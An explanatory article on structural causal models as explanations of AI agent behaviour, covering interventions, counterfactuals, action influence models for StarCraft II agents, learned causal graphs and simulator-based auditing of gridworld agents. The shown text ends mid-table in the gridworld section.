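# Structural causal models as explanations of agent decisions, and how far they can be audited

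## Structural causal models, interventions and agents

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each with an equation that states how its value depends on its direct causes and on background factors that the model does not explain. The geneticist Sewall Wright worked with equations of this kind in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later gave the framework the form most researchers now use (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011, *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*). SCMs are common in medicine, economics and the social sciences. People also use them to explain the behaviour of an agent, meaning any system that picks actions in response to its situation, such as a program that plays a video game, a self-driving car or a language model that operates software. The explainer writes a small model of the agent and its surroundings, forces one variable to a new value, and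 works out whether the agent would still have acted as it did.

A causal summary is a small SCM offered as a readable account of a more complicated agent. A person can follow the summary on paper, while the agent may be a neural network with millions of parameters. Because the summary is somebody's account of the agent, others may want to audit it. In an audit, someone who did not produce the explanation checks it against evidence the explainer does not control. What an auditor could check depends on a few definitions and assumptions, which can be shown with a very simple agent.

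### A delivery robot

A delivery robot has a battery charge of 50 and an order for an address at distance 4. Both values come from outside the model, because the charge depends on the robot's last trip and the distance depends on where the customer lives. Three equations determine everything else in the model.

- energy needed := 10 × distance
- margin := battery − energy needed
- action := recharge if margin is below 20, otherwise deliver

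Barbero and Sandu (2019), in *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams*, write := instead of an equals sign because a structural equation runs in only one direction. In the robot's model, distance determines the energy needed, not the other way round. The model's causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those whose equations use it. Here arrows run from distance to energy needed, from energy needed and battery to margin, and from margin to action. The last equation is the robot's policy, the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation.

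Solving the equations in order, from causes to effects, shows what the robot does. The energy needed is 40, the margin is 10, and the robot recharges.

The do-operator, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Under do(distance = 2), the energy needed falls to 20, the margin rises to 30, and the robot delivers. It would also deliver at distance 3, where the margin would be exactly 20. So a person who asks why the robot recharged can get a definite answer: the address was too far for the robot's charge, and the robot would have delivered at any distance up to 3.

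An intervention on the action itself, do(action = deliver), cuts the arrow from margin to action and sends the robot out whatever the margin is. Battery, distance and margin keep their values, because the effects of an intervention travel only in the direction of the arrows.

| | Battery | Distance | Energy needed | Margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual episode | 50 | 4 | 40 | 10 | recharge |
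| do(distance = 2) | 50 | 2 | 20 | 30 | deliver |
| do(action = deliver) | 50 | 4 | 40 | 10 | deliver |

### Observing and intervening

Observing that a variable has some value differs from forcing it to take that value. Suppose the robot logs many trips, all starting from a charge of 50, half to distance 2 and half to distance 4. An analyst who selects the entries marked "deliver" finds only short trips. This is conditioning, or restricting attention to the cases where something happened. It makes the delivery evidence about the distance, so P(distance = 2 | action = deliver) = 1. If the analyst instead forces the robot to deliver every time, half the trips are still long, and P(distance = 2 | do(action = deliver)) = 1/2.

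Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, illustrate the difference between observing and intervening with a field sprinkler that a sensor turns on in sunny weather. Someone who sees the sprinkler running may conclude that the sun is out, but switching it on by hand gives no information about the weather.

This matters for agents because the easiest evidence to get is often a log of undisturbed behaviour, which shows which variables were correlated. Whether the robot would have acted differently at another distance is a question about intervening, and answering it from the log requires further assumptions.

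### Counterfactuals

The robot's trips so far cost exactly 10 units of energy per unit of distance. Real trips vary with the wind, the load and the state of the tyres, so a more honest equation adds a noise term:

- energy needed := 10 × distance + noise

The noise is a background, or "exogenous", factor. In one episode, the battery was at 50, the distance was 4, and the energy needed turned out to be 45. The margin was 5, and the robot recharged. Would it have delivered on that same occasion if the distance had been 2?

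A claim about what would have happened in one observed episode, with the background factors kept as they were, is a counterfactual. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it by three steps, which go by the names abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise from what happened. An energy need of 45 at distance 4 means the noise was 5.
2. Intervene: do(distance = 2).
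3. Recompute with the inferred noise. The energy needed is 20 + 5 = 25, the margin is 25, and the robot delivers.

If we skipped the inference and drew fresh noise, we might get 15. The energy needed would then be 35 and the margin 15, so the robot would recharge. That correctly describes what can happen on some trip to distance 2, but it is wrong for this trip, on which the extra energy use was 5.

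Often the evidence does not determine the exact value of the noise, so the inference gives a probability distribution over possible values. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) describe the counterfactual as an ordinary intervention computed with these updated probabilities instead of the general ones. In their example, a patient takes a drug and recovers. The recovery is evidence about the patient's condition, so a doctor who asks what would have happened without the drug should take the recovery into account.

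In practice, it is easy to answer one question in place of the other. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found this mistake in driving world models, neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would record along a given path. In one of their cases, a red car emerges from a side street during a recorded drive, and the question is what the camera would have recorded had the driver accelerated. The usual procedure gives the network the opening frames and the new path but not the rest of the recording, so the network has no information about the red car and can produce a fluent video without it. The researchers could measure the error because they staged their episodes in a driving simulator, with the other vehicles on predetermined courses, and could replay the same world along a different path, which is impossible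 with a real drive.

That last point is a difficulty for any auditor, and the lack of a replay is only part of it. Counterfactual answers also depend on how the noise enters the equations, which experiments may not be able to determine. Suppose the noise is +15 or −15 with equal chance, and a trip to distance 4 needed 55 units, so the noise was +15. If noise adds to the energy needed on every route, the trip to distance 2 would have needed 35 units and the robot would have recharged. But if the noise is wind, and it is a headwind on the long route and a tailwind on the short one, the equation for the short route subtracts the noise. The trip to distance 2 would then have needed only 5 units, and the robot would have delivered.

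Both models give the same probabilities for every new trial. Energy is equally likely to be 55 or 25 at distance 4, and equally likely to be 35 or 5 at distance 2. An auditor therefore can't distinguish the models by running more trials that record only distance and energy, even though the models give different predictions for what this robot would have done on this trip. The auditor would have to measure the wind, which would make it an ordinary variable instead of a background factor.

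Measurement error is another problem. In *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2026) ran the three steps on simulated systems in which tiny differences grow quickly, such as the Lorenz equations for atmospheric convection. When a parameter was slightly wrong, the reconstruction of what had happened could still be accurate while the prediction of what would have happened was badly wrong. Such errors have little time to grow when a robot makes one decision, but they may grow large when an agent takes thousands of steps in a row.

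The phrase "had the robot delivered" is also ambiguous. It can mean that something overrode the robot's policy and sent it out with a margin of 5, or that its situation was different, with a fuller battery or a nearer address, so that its ordinary policy led it to deliver. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) distinguishes these readings. The first is an interventional counterfactual, which changes an equation and keeps the background factors fixed. The second is a backtracking counterfactual, which keeps the equations and traces the difference to the background factors. Work with SCMs normally uses the interventional reading.

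### What a hand-drawn graph assumes

The calculation gives the same result whether or not the graph represents the robot accurately. The result applies to the real robot only if several conditions are met.

The graph must have no loops. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, notes that without loops the equations have exactly one solution for each setting of the background factors. If the robot's battery charge is a single variable, its graph has a loop, because recharging raises the charge, which raises the margin, which decides whether the robot recharges. Modellers usually remove such a loop by using separate variables for the charge before and after the decision. If they leave it in, the equations can have odd solutions. Rückschloß and Weitkämper give the example of two neighbouring houses, each of which catches fire if the other burns. In one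 solution both houses are on fire, though nothing set either of them alight.

Leaving a common cause out of the model leads to errors that are harder to notice. Suppose the analyst did not know that the robot uses 10 units of charge per unit of distance and estimated the rate from logs. On warm days the robot takes a bridge, travels distance 2 and needs 20 units. Cold weather closes the bridge, which lengthens the trip to 4, and drains 15 extra units, so the log shows 55. From a line through those two points, the analyst would predict that a trip of distance 2 needs 20 units and that the robot, with its charge of 50, would deliver. But on a cold day do(distance = 2) gives 35 units and a margin of 15, and the robot recharges. The weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together beyond any effect of one on the other.

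In the equations, this condition is the assumption that the noise terms are independent of each other, which Lange and Kording call "a modeling approximation or a convenient fiction". Learning the graph from data still requires this assumption. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) infer the arrows for a strategy-game agent from recorded play, using features that experts chose, such as the number of barracks or workers on each side. To interpret the arrows as causal, they assume that these features include everything relevant.

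The arrows must also point the right way, and it may not be possible to tell the direction from logs. Energy and distance rise together in the robot's records, and a graph with the arrow running from energy to distance could fit them just as well. Loading the robot with bricks raises the energy needed without changing the distance to the address, which shows that the arrow should run from distance to energy. Some systems have no fixed causal direction. Lange and Kording describe a ring of dominoes in which the direction of causation depends on which domino a person pushes and which way.

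Modularity is the assumption that one equation can change without the others changing. Under this assumption, do(distance = 2) leaves the factor of 10 unchanged. But the only way to bring the address within distance 2 may be a steep ramp that uses 25 units per unit of distance. The trip would then need 50 units, the margin would be zero, and the robot would recharge, although the graph predicts a delivery. Similarly, do(action = deliver) could fail if the robot's software detects the override and switches to a different mode. Lange and Kording report critics' objection that in many real systems no physically possible intervention changes only one mechanism.

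Finally, it must be possible to set the variables separately. The margin is defined as the battery level minus the energy need, so with a battery of 50 and a need of 40 it must be 10, and do(margin = 30) contradicts the definition. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) discuss the same problem with cholesterol in *Causal Models with Constraints*. Total cholesterol is the sum of its kinds, so nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180. They call a change to the total alone "ambiguous", because many different changes to the parts would bring it about. Similarly, a margin of 30 could come from a battery of 70 or from an address at distance 2. Both lead this robot to deliver, but the customer at distance 2 gets the parcel sooner, so a richer model would have to specify which change was made.

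Halpern and Hitchcock separate the choice of variables in a structural causal model from its equations. The choice is partly subjective, so an outsider can only argue for or against it. Once the variables are fixed, the equations predict the results of interventions. Those predictions are objectively right or wrong, so an outsider could in principle test them.

However, testing the claims requires some agreement about what counts as the intervention. An inspector might give the robot an address at distance 2 and see it recharge anyway. The modeller could reply that the new address is uphill, so the inspector also changed the energy equation and did not perform do(distance = 2). That reply may be fair, but if the modeller accepts a trial as do(distance = 2) only when the result matches the prediction, no trial can count against the model.

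Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, prove a general version of this. Their proof concerns causal Bayesian networks, which resemble SCMs but use probabilities in place of equations, and they think the same considerations apply equally to SCMs. If the model's own definition of an intervention determines which real actions count as interventions, then every model that fits the undisturbed data passes every test. So both sides of an audit need to agree, before the trial, which physical procedure stands for which do-operation.

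### Actual causes

Explanations of agents often end in a statement such as "the robot recharged because the address was far away". This is a claim of actual causation, about what caused what in one episode. The best-known SCM definition of actual causation comes from Halpern and Pearl. In Halpern's 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, X = x and the outcome both happened. Second, changing X to some other value would have prevented the outcome, possibly with certain other variables held at their actual values. Third, no smaller subset of the variables in X would meet the first two conditions.

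In the episode without noise, a distance of 4 qualifies as an actual cause of recharging, since do(distance = 2) leads to delivery. A battery of 50 also qualifies, since do(battery = 70) gives a margin of 30. The definition does not rank the two causes, and it applies whether or not the robot itself could have made either change.

Halpern's definition of a cause allows other variables to be held at their actual values so that it can handle backup causes. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, the bottle would still have shattered without her throw, so the legal "but-for" test does not count her throw as a cause. Halpern's definition does, because it allows us to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and in that case the bottle would not have shattered without Suzy's throw. The definition does not count Billy's throw as a cause. This result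 depends on the model having variables for whose rock hit. Halpern and Hitchcock, who use an earlier version of the definition, show that a model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle makes both throws causes. The outcome of a dispute about why an agent acted can therefore depend on whether the model omits a variable.

### What the graph describes

The robot's graph mixes facts about the environment with facts about the policy. The effect of distance on the energy needed is a fact about the environment, and a mechanic can test it with a power meter while the robot's decision software is off. The rule that the robot recharges when its margin is below 20 is part of the policy, so testing it means putting the robot in various situations and watching what it does. *Agent Incentives* (2021) separates the two with a causal influence diagram, whose arrows show the causal structure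 of the environment and which leaves the agent's decision open. The diagram becomes a complete SCM only when someone supplies a policy.

A graph may also describe the agent's beliefs. Suppose the robot looks up distances on a stored map. A road crew opens a shortcut that reduces the true distance to 2, but the map still has 4. The true margin is now 30, but the robot's software calculates 10, so the robot recharges. Correcting the map would change the action without any change to the road. Modelling beliefs also gives do(margin = 30) a possible meaning. The true margin cannot change unless the battery or the road does, but an engineer can overwrite the margin stored in the robot's memory.

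An agent's beliefs can explain its behaviour even when they are wrong. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent that is unsure which SCM is true, picks the action that looks best given its beliefs, and revises those beliefs based on what it observes. The revision need not lead to the truth. In the paper's example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes the sun would not otherwise rise. Since nobody ever skips the ritual, the tribe never observes anything that contradicts this belief. An SCM used to predict the tribe's behaviour therefore needs an arrow from the ritual to the sunrise, which an SCM used to predict the sunrise must omit.

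### Recomputing and running

The answers in the table above came from re-evaluating the equations, which means substituting the new value and recomputing the rest without the robot. The alternative is simulating, which means making the change in a running environment and letting the agent act again. Each such run is called a rollout.

Re-evaluating the equations is quick and anyone can repeat it, but the result shows only what the equations imply, including any mistakes in them. The modelled robot cannot get lost or respond to a cue that nobody wrote into the equations. In a simulation, the agent's own software makes the decision, so its behaviour can differ from what the analyst predicted. The surroundings are still a model, however, and may omit a relevant feature, such as a hill in a street.

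Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind combine the two in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020). They estimate unknown probabilities in a small SCM from rollouts, use the SCM to answer their questions, and advise checking the answers in the simulator. The simulator also controls the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its chance events. An analyst who keeps the seed and changes one thing reruns the same episode with the same chance events, which gives a counterfactual without having to infer the noise. A new seed gives a fresh draw of the noise.

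## A hand-drawn causal graph for a StarCraft II agent

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. The resulting policy is usually a neural network, so people can rarely read it as they could the delivery robot's one-line policy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) proposed explaining agents trained this way with a small SCM, and knew of no earlier work that had done so.

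Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a video game in which each player builds a base, trains an army and tries to destroy the opponent. The agent's four actions are building a supply depot, building barracks, training a soldier and attacking. Barracks produce the soldiers, and the number of supply depots limits how many soldiers a player can have.

### The graph and its equations

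The researchers drew the graph by hand. It has nine variables: the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and army units; the army's health and location; the enemy's location; and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The last two lead to the reward.

In an ordinary SCM, each variable has one equation. In this graph, each arrow carries the name of an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. Madumal and colleagues call the result an action influence model. Two of its equations have this form:

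- army units := f(supply depots, barracks), when the agent trains a soldier
- supply depots := g(workers), when the agent builds a supply depot

The graph determines which variables go into f and g, and regression estimates their parameters. During the agent's training, a program stores the state, action, reward and next state for each step of play. It then draws stored steps at random and, for each one, adjusts only the equation for the action taken, so if the agent built a depot, the program adjusts g but not f.

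Building a depot raises the number of depots by one, but g in the depot equation takes only the number of workers as input, so it cannot add one to the previous count. The regression can only find how many depots the agent tends to have with a given number of workers, which depends partly on the game and partly on the agent's habits.

Madumal and colleagues argue that people can easily specify the direction of the arrows by hand, and that these choices can be tested against data. The first claim is plausible for a game with known rules, but the second is only partly right. A regression can show that an arrow has no predictive value but, as with the robot's logs, a good fit does not show that the arrow is causal.

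The model also has no equation that determines which action the agent takes. Actions appear as labels on arrows. The robot's graph, by contrast, had an arrow from margin to action, and the equation for the action was the robot's policy.

### Answers to "why" and "why not"

Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot. The program starts from the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches the reward. The chain runs from supply depots to army units, then to destroyed units and destroyed buildings. Since a long chain would overwhelm the reader, the program reports only the immediate effect of the action and the variables that earn the reward.

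Answering a "why not" question requires a second chain to compare with the first. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The program compares the actual state with an alternative set of values, which the paper calls a "counterfactual instantiation". The only difference is the number of supply depots, S, which is 3 in the alternative instead of 1. A template then produces the explanation that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

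The paper's formal definition does not seem to yield the 3. Under that definition, variables that come before the alternative action keep their current values, and the program uses the fitted equations to compute those that come after it. The chain for building barracks runs from barracks to army units to destroyed units and buildings. It does not include supply depots, so S should have stayed at 1. But Madumal and colleagues also describe the alternative state informally, as the "optimal" conditions for choosing the other action, and say the example requires the optimal value of S. The 3 therefore most likely comes from the depot equation, which may give 3 depots for an agent with 12 workers.

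Neither version is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because an action influence model never infers the background factors (the noise). It sets every state variable to its observed value and then computes forward. The paper notes that setting the variables this way makes the background factors irrelevant.

In a hypothetical case, f predicts 25 army units after a round of training, but the record shows 22 because the enemy killed three recruits. If f predicts 29 units for an agent with more depots, the action influence model gives 29, whereas a counterfactual with additive noise would subtract the same three units and give 26.

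The omission may matter little for a question asked at the moment of decision, because there is no outcome yet from which to infer the noise. But StarCraft II hides part of the game from each player. Earlier losses are evidence about an enemy the agent cannot see, and equations in nine current variables do not include that evidence. The omission would matter more in an investigation after the battle, when the investigator knows how it went.

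The informal description is closer to a backtracking question: how would the situation have had to differ for the agent to build barracks under its ordinary policy? An explainer needs the policy to answer this, and the model has no equation for the policy. The program got its answer by re-evaluating equations, not by giving the agent three depots and letting it play on.

### How well the model predicts the agent

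Madumal and colleagues use the equations to predict the agent's next action. Their program computes what each equation gives for the current state, finds the variable whose actual value is furthest from that result, and predicts the action attached to that variable's equation. If the agent has one depot and the equation gives three, the gap is two, and the program predicts that the agent will build a depot unless another variable has a larger gap. This method assumes that the agent is trying to play optimally and will take whichever action corrects the largest gap.

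With linear regression, this rule correctly predicted 94.7% of the StarCraft II agent's actions. Its accuracy was lower in five standard test environments, ranging from 83.8% for an agent that balances a pole on a cart to 56.9% for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. BipedalWalker's actions are continuous quantities, which the model cannot handle accurately. Replacing linear regression with a neural network made little difference in most environments.

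These figures measure the equations and the added rule together. They also lack a base rate, because the paper does not report how often the agent took each action. If the agent attacked on most steps, a program that always predicted an attack would also score well.

The researchers then tested whether the explanations helped people. They recruited 120 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five clips of the agent playing. One group saw only the video. A second could ask "why" and "why not" questions and received answers that named a variable the action was likely to increase. The third received the causal explanations, and the fourth received a more detailed version.

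Each participant then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing, so the maximum was 16.

| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable only | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

A participant who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the last two groups had learned very little. The group with causal explanations did significantly better than the group with video only (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). These p-values follow the paper's table of comparisons, because its text assigns them to the wrong pairs. The group with detailed explanations did not do significantly better than either comparison group.

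Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones. They did not report significantly better understanding, although their predictions had improved. There was no significant difference on any of the four measures of trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft II player, in which case an explanation that raised trust would have been misleading.

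The prediction test is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because the researchers scored the answers against what the agent did. But it does not show what the participants learned. They rated their own experience of StarCraft II at 2.02 out of 5 on average. A graph of the game can teach beginners what a sensible player does next, which is often enough to predict a sensible agent without learning anything about its policy.

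### A good move and the agent's reason for making it

The main objection to action influence models is that the graph describes how actions affect the game, so it can justify an action without identifying what led the agent to take it. The same four researchers accepted this point in a follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They write that structural equations of this kind model the environment and not the policy, so the resulting explanations show "why an action would be a good idea".

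Imaginary agent A builds a supply depot whenever it has too few for its number of workers, while imaginary agent B builds one every two minutes, whatever the state of the game. If both usually have three depots by the time they have 12 workers, regression will fit much the same depot equation to both, and the method will give them the same explanation. Setting the number of depots to three, written do(S = 3), would distinguish them, because A would turn to something else and B would build another depot on schedule. An auditor would have to run the agents to find this out, as researchers have done with simpler agents in simulated gridworlds.

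The method also cannot report that an action had no good reason behind it. In the StarCraft II graph, each of the four actions leads to the reward through some chain, so the program can produce a reason for any action in any state, including a blunder.

One defence is that training makes rewarded actions more likely, so if an agent plays well, an action's benefits are a fair guess at why training led the agent to take it. But this defence supports the explanation only as far as the agent is competent, and people often want explanations for an agent's mistakes and odd habits.

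### A decision tree in place of the policy

To remedy this, the follow-up paper adds a model of the policy. The researchers record which action the agent takes in each state and train a decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the agent has more than two barracks. This technique is common. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 17 works that use it.

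Even a small decision tree, with no more leaves than the agent had actions, predicted the agents' actions better than the structural equations did in all six environments.

| Environment | Structural equations (linear regression) | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 83.8% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 68.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
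| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree gives a "why not" question a clearer meaning. In one example, the StarCraft II agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The program finds the test in the tree that separates the two actions, "more than 2 barracks", and moves the value just past the boundary, to 1.99. The tree then predicts that the agent will build barracks. Since the agent cannot have 1.99 barracks, in practice this means that it would have built another if it had two or fewer.

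That is a claim about what the agent would do in a different state, and an auditor could test it by starting the agent from the same position with two barracks. The test could fail even if the tree predicts ordinary play very well. The number of barracks rises along with many other things in ordinary play, so the tree may have split on barracks when the neural network was responding to something else, such as army size.

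The paper's method of combining the tree with the hand-drawn graph brings back part of the original problem. It treats the tree's tests as candidate reasons and discards any variable that is not on the causal chain from the action to the reward. In one example, the tree uses both the number of army units and the number of barracks to choose a supply depot, but the explanation mentions only army units. The number of barracks is "causally irrelevant" to what a depot achieves, but it may still have influenced the choice, and an auditor would want to know if an agent responds to something irrelevant.

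The "distal" part of the method concerns future actions. When the researchers asked 30 people to explain the behaviour of StarCraft II agents, the 240 explanations often referred to what the agent would do later. They therefore trained a second neural network to predict the later action that the current action makes possible. An explanation might then be that the agent trains soldiers because it has fewer than the optimal 18, and that training them will enable it to attack.

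A study with 90 participants compared distal explanations, the earlier causal explanations and no explanation in three tasks. Distal explanations clearly beat causal ones only in the task where participants had to cooperate with the agent, with 81% correct answers against 50%. Participants in that task had to say what they themselves should do next, so the result is better evidence that the explanations help teamwork than that they reveal the agent's policy. The difference was not significant in the other two tasks, a battle and a rescue mission.

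The study also only weakly supports the original method. In the battle task, causal explanations had a significant advantage over no explanation by one statistical test (p = 0.019) but not by another (p = 0.056). They had no significant advantage in the other two tasks.

The researchers drew all the causal graphs by hand, for the three StarCraft II tasks and the five other environments, and they acknowledge that this may be infeasible in larger domains. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), a position paper, also calls the need for a ready-made causal model a weakness and says that building a full causal graph is an open problem.

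### Learning the graph from play

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, replace the hand-drawn graph with one that a program learns from records of play. The possible causes are the current state variables and the action, and the possible effects are the state variables one step later. The program draws an arrow from a possible cause to a possible effect if a statistical test finds that the cause still carries information about the effect once all the other current variables are known. Every arrow runs forward in time, so nobody has to decide its direction.

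Neural networks then learn the equations, along with weights that measure how much each variable matters under a given action. To explain an action, the program simulates several steps ahead and keeps the paths that lead to the reward. The simulation uses the learned equations for the environment and the agent's own policy for its later actions.

The researchers tested their method for learning the graph in a simple environment they built with misleading correlations and known dependencies. The method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. When they skipped the statistical tests and used only the weights, accuracy fell to 90.0%. In a StarCraft II task, using only the weights also produced explanations in which the number of supply depots grows naturally with time.

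That task, Build-Marine, rewards the agent for each soldier it produces within 15 minutes. The learned graph correctly showed that barracks require a supply depot and that soldiers require barracks. But it had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers collect the minerals that serve as money. Yu and colleagues say the arrow is missing because the agent had not explored building more workers enough for the effect to appear in the data.

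In Build-Marine, the agent trained partly on rollouts generated by the same model that is used to explain it. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. Their argument answers the main objection better than a more accurate graph of the game would. In those rollouts workers brought in no money, so the agent had less incentive to build them. The missing arrow is a mistake about StarCraft II, but it may help to explain the agent, much as the tribe's false belief about the sunrise explained its ritual.

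This reply is limited, however, because the trained policy is a separate neural network that picks actions without using the graph. The shared model is therefore evidence of what the agent learned from, but two policies trained on it could still respond to different features of the same state.

The reply also does not apply to the paper's other main example, a simulated moon lander, because there the researchers fitted the causal model to an existing policy. The program found no causes for the variable that records whether the lander has come to rest. Yu and colleagues conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the policy. But they also say that the data offered too few opportunities to discover what causes the lander to come to rest, and a gap in the data about the environment is weak evidence about what the policy responds to.

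People still made many of the choices. The researchers reduced the hundreds of variables that the game's interface provides to six: workers, soldiers, barracks, supply depots, money and time. They let the agent decide only what to build, and used fixed rules for details such as where to place a building. They also defined the reward and set the thresholds that determine how many arrows appear.

### Strategic causal networks

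CausalXRL, the 2026 system from Zhang and colleagues that infers arrows from recorded play, drops the action labels. The researchers argue that these labels are of little use in a game where each player commands many units at once. Attacking units can do little except attack, so an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" will appear whenever they are destroying the base, which a viewer could already see.

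Zhang and colleagues' main test case is MicroRTS, a small strategy game for AI research. The variables are the numbers of each type of unit on each side, and they call the graph for a particular game state a strategic causal network. For each pair of variables, a statistical model estimates how changing one would alter the other, with the others held constant. The program draws an arrow if the middle 95% of its estimates are all positive or all negative. The model also includes elapsed time, which would otherwise be a confounder.

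A user can then ask what would happen if the agent had more barracks, and follow the arrows to see the effect on the number of enemy Heavies, a type of strong fighting unit. In one case, the graph implied that giving the agent more Heavies would leave the enemy with fewer. The researchers gave the agent more Heavies in the game, and one of the agent's Heavies destroyed an enemy Heavy. This agrees with the graph, but so would almost any fight that a strong unit won.

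Zhang and colleagues state that the graphs are surrogates for the policy's behaviour over the recorded games and do not recover the agent's internal reasoning. The graphs are hard to interpret even as accounts of behaviour, because the number of units on each side depends on the rules and both players' policies. The opponent in these games was a program that won a MicroRTS competition in 2020. Some of the arrows might change with a different opponent, even if the agent stayed the same.

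The graph also depends on the choice of threshold. When the researchers raised the requirement from 90% to 95% of the estimates, five arrows disappeared, including the one from enemy barracks to enemy Heavies. In MicroRTS, only barracks can produce Heavies, so a missing arrow does not show that there is no causal link. At 99%, three more disappeared, including two that ran in opposite directions between the agent's Heavies and its Ranged units. The researchers had interpreted this pair as a trade-off in the agent's production priorities, which was one of the graph's few apparent findings about the policy and among its least stable.

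In a separate test, the researchers included the action as a variable with arrows running into it, which is much closer to a model of the policy. The graph predicted 86.0% of actions in a reduced version of MicroRTS, against 80.3% for a decision tree, though the tree predicted better in a pole-balancing task (94.1% against 91.4%). The test left out states in which the graph gave no cause for the action, and therefore no explanation, so these states did not lower its score.

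Eight experienced strategy-game players also tried the system. They correctly predicted what would happen next in the game 8 times out of 8 with the causal graphs and 4 times out of 8 without them. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory because the numbers are too small for firm statistical conclusions.

The paper sets out a procedure for choosing the variables. Experts watch recorded games and propose features separately, discuss disagreements while viewing the relevant clip, and then vote, with each vote weighted by the expert's confidence. This gives an outsider a record of why a variable is in the graph, but it does not prevent the graph from omitting a feature that no expert thought of.

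Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026) apply the approach outside games in *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*. Their agent controls a wireless network in a simulator called mobile-env. They use the simulator to learn an SCM of how the network changes and how the agent earns its reward, then use the SCM to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals. They report that the model closely approximates the simulated network, with little loss in the agent's performance.

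People still have to build the simulator and define the reward. The objection to the StarCraft II graph also applies here, because the SCM describes the network and the reward. The SCM can show why an action leads to a higher reward, but to find out which features of the network's state prompted the agent to take that action, someone would have to change those features and rerun the agent.

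## Testing causal hypotheses about gridworld agents in a simulator

The central step in Déletang and colleagues' method is to change a feature and rerun the agent. They work with gridworlds, where an agent moves up, down, left or right across square tiles. An analyst watches the agent, guesses what drives its behaviour, and writes the guess as an SCM with two or three main variables. The analyst then estimates the model's probabilities from rollouts, uses the model to answer do-questions, and checks the answers in the simulator. Unlike the StarCraft II graph, most of these SCMs include the agent's choice as a variable with arrows running into it, so they are hypotheses about the policy.

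In each of the researchers' six cases, the analyst treats the agent as a black box, with no access to its network or training history. But the researchers trained the agents themselves and, in several cases, deliberately gave one of a pair of agents the flaw that the test was meant to reveal. The cases therefore show that the tests work when the analyst already has the right hypothesis.

### Rewinding and branching

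At each time step t, the simulator computes the state of the world (w), what the agent observes (o), the agent's memory (m) and its action (a):

- wₜ := W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)
- oₜ := O(wₜ, ω)
- mₜ := M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)
- aₜ := A(mₜ, ω)

The only background factor is ω, the random seed. These equations form an SCM of the agent and its world, but nobody could read it as an explanation because M and A stand for a neural network. The analyst's small SCM is a causal summary of this large one.

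With the seed fixed, the analyst can rewind to any step and replay what followed, or change something at that step and run a new branch. If the analyst adds a lava tile beside the agent at step 5, the two branches share a seed and their first four steps, so any later difference comes from the lava. An auditor who repeats this should check how the program uses its seed. If it draws random numbers one after another, a branch that draws one extra number will get different random numbers from then on.

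Some branches start from situations the agent would never have reached by itself. The existing rollouts don't cover what happens there, so the analyst has to run new ones from that point.

### Grass, sand and a reward pill

The clearest case is a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. Agent A trained in only two versions of the maze, one with a sand floor and the pill on the left, the other with a grass floor and the pill on the right. Agent B trained in all four combinations of floor and pill position. Both agents nearly always reach the pill in the two mazes Agent A trained in, so watching them there does not show whether they are following the pill or the floor.

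The SCM has variables for the pill's location (R), the floor (F) and the end of the maze the agent reaches (T). Arrows run from R and F to T. An unobserved confounder, whatever process lays out the mazes, determines both R and F.

Déletang and colleagues picked one of the two original mazes at random, decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm, and let the agent go. They estimated these probabilities from 1,000 rollouts:

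| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left, given that the pill is on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
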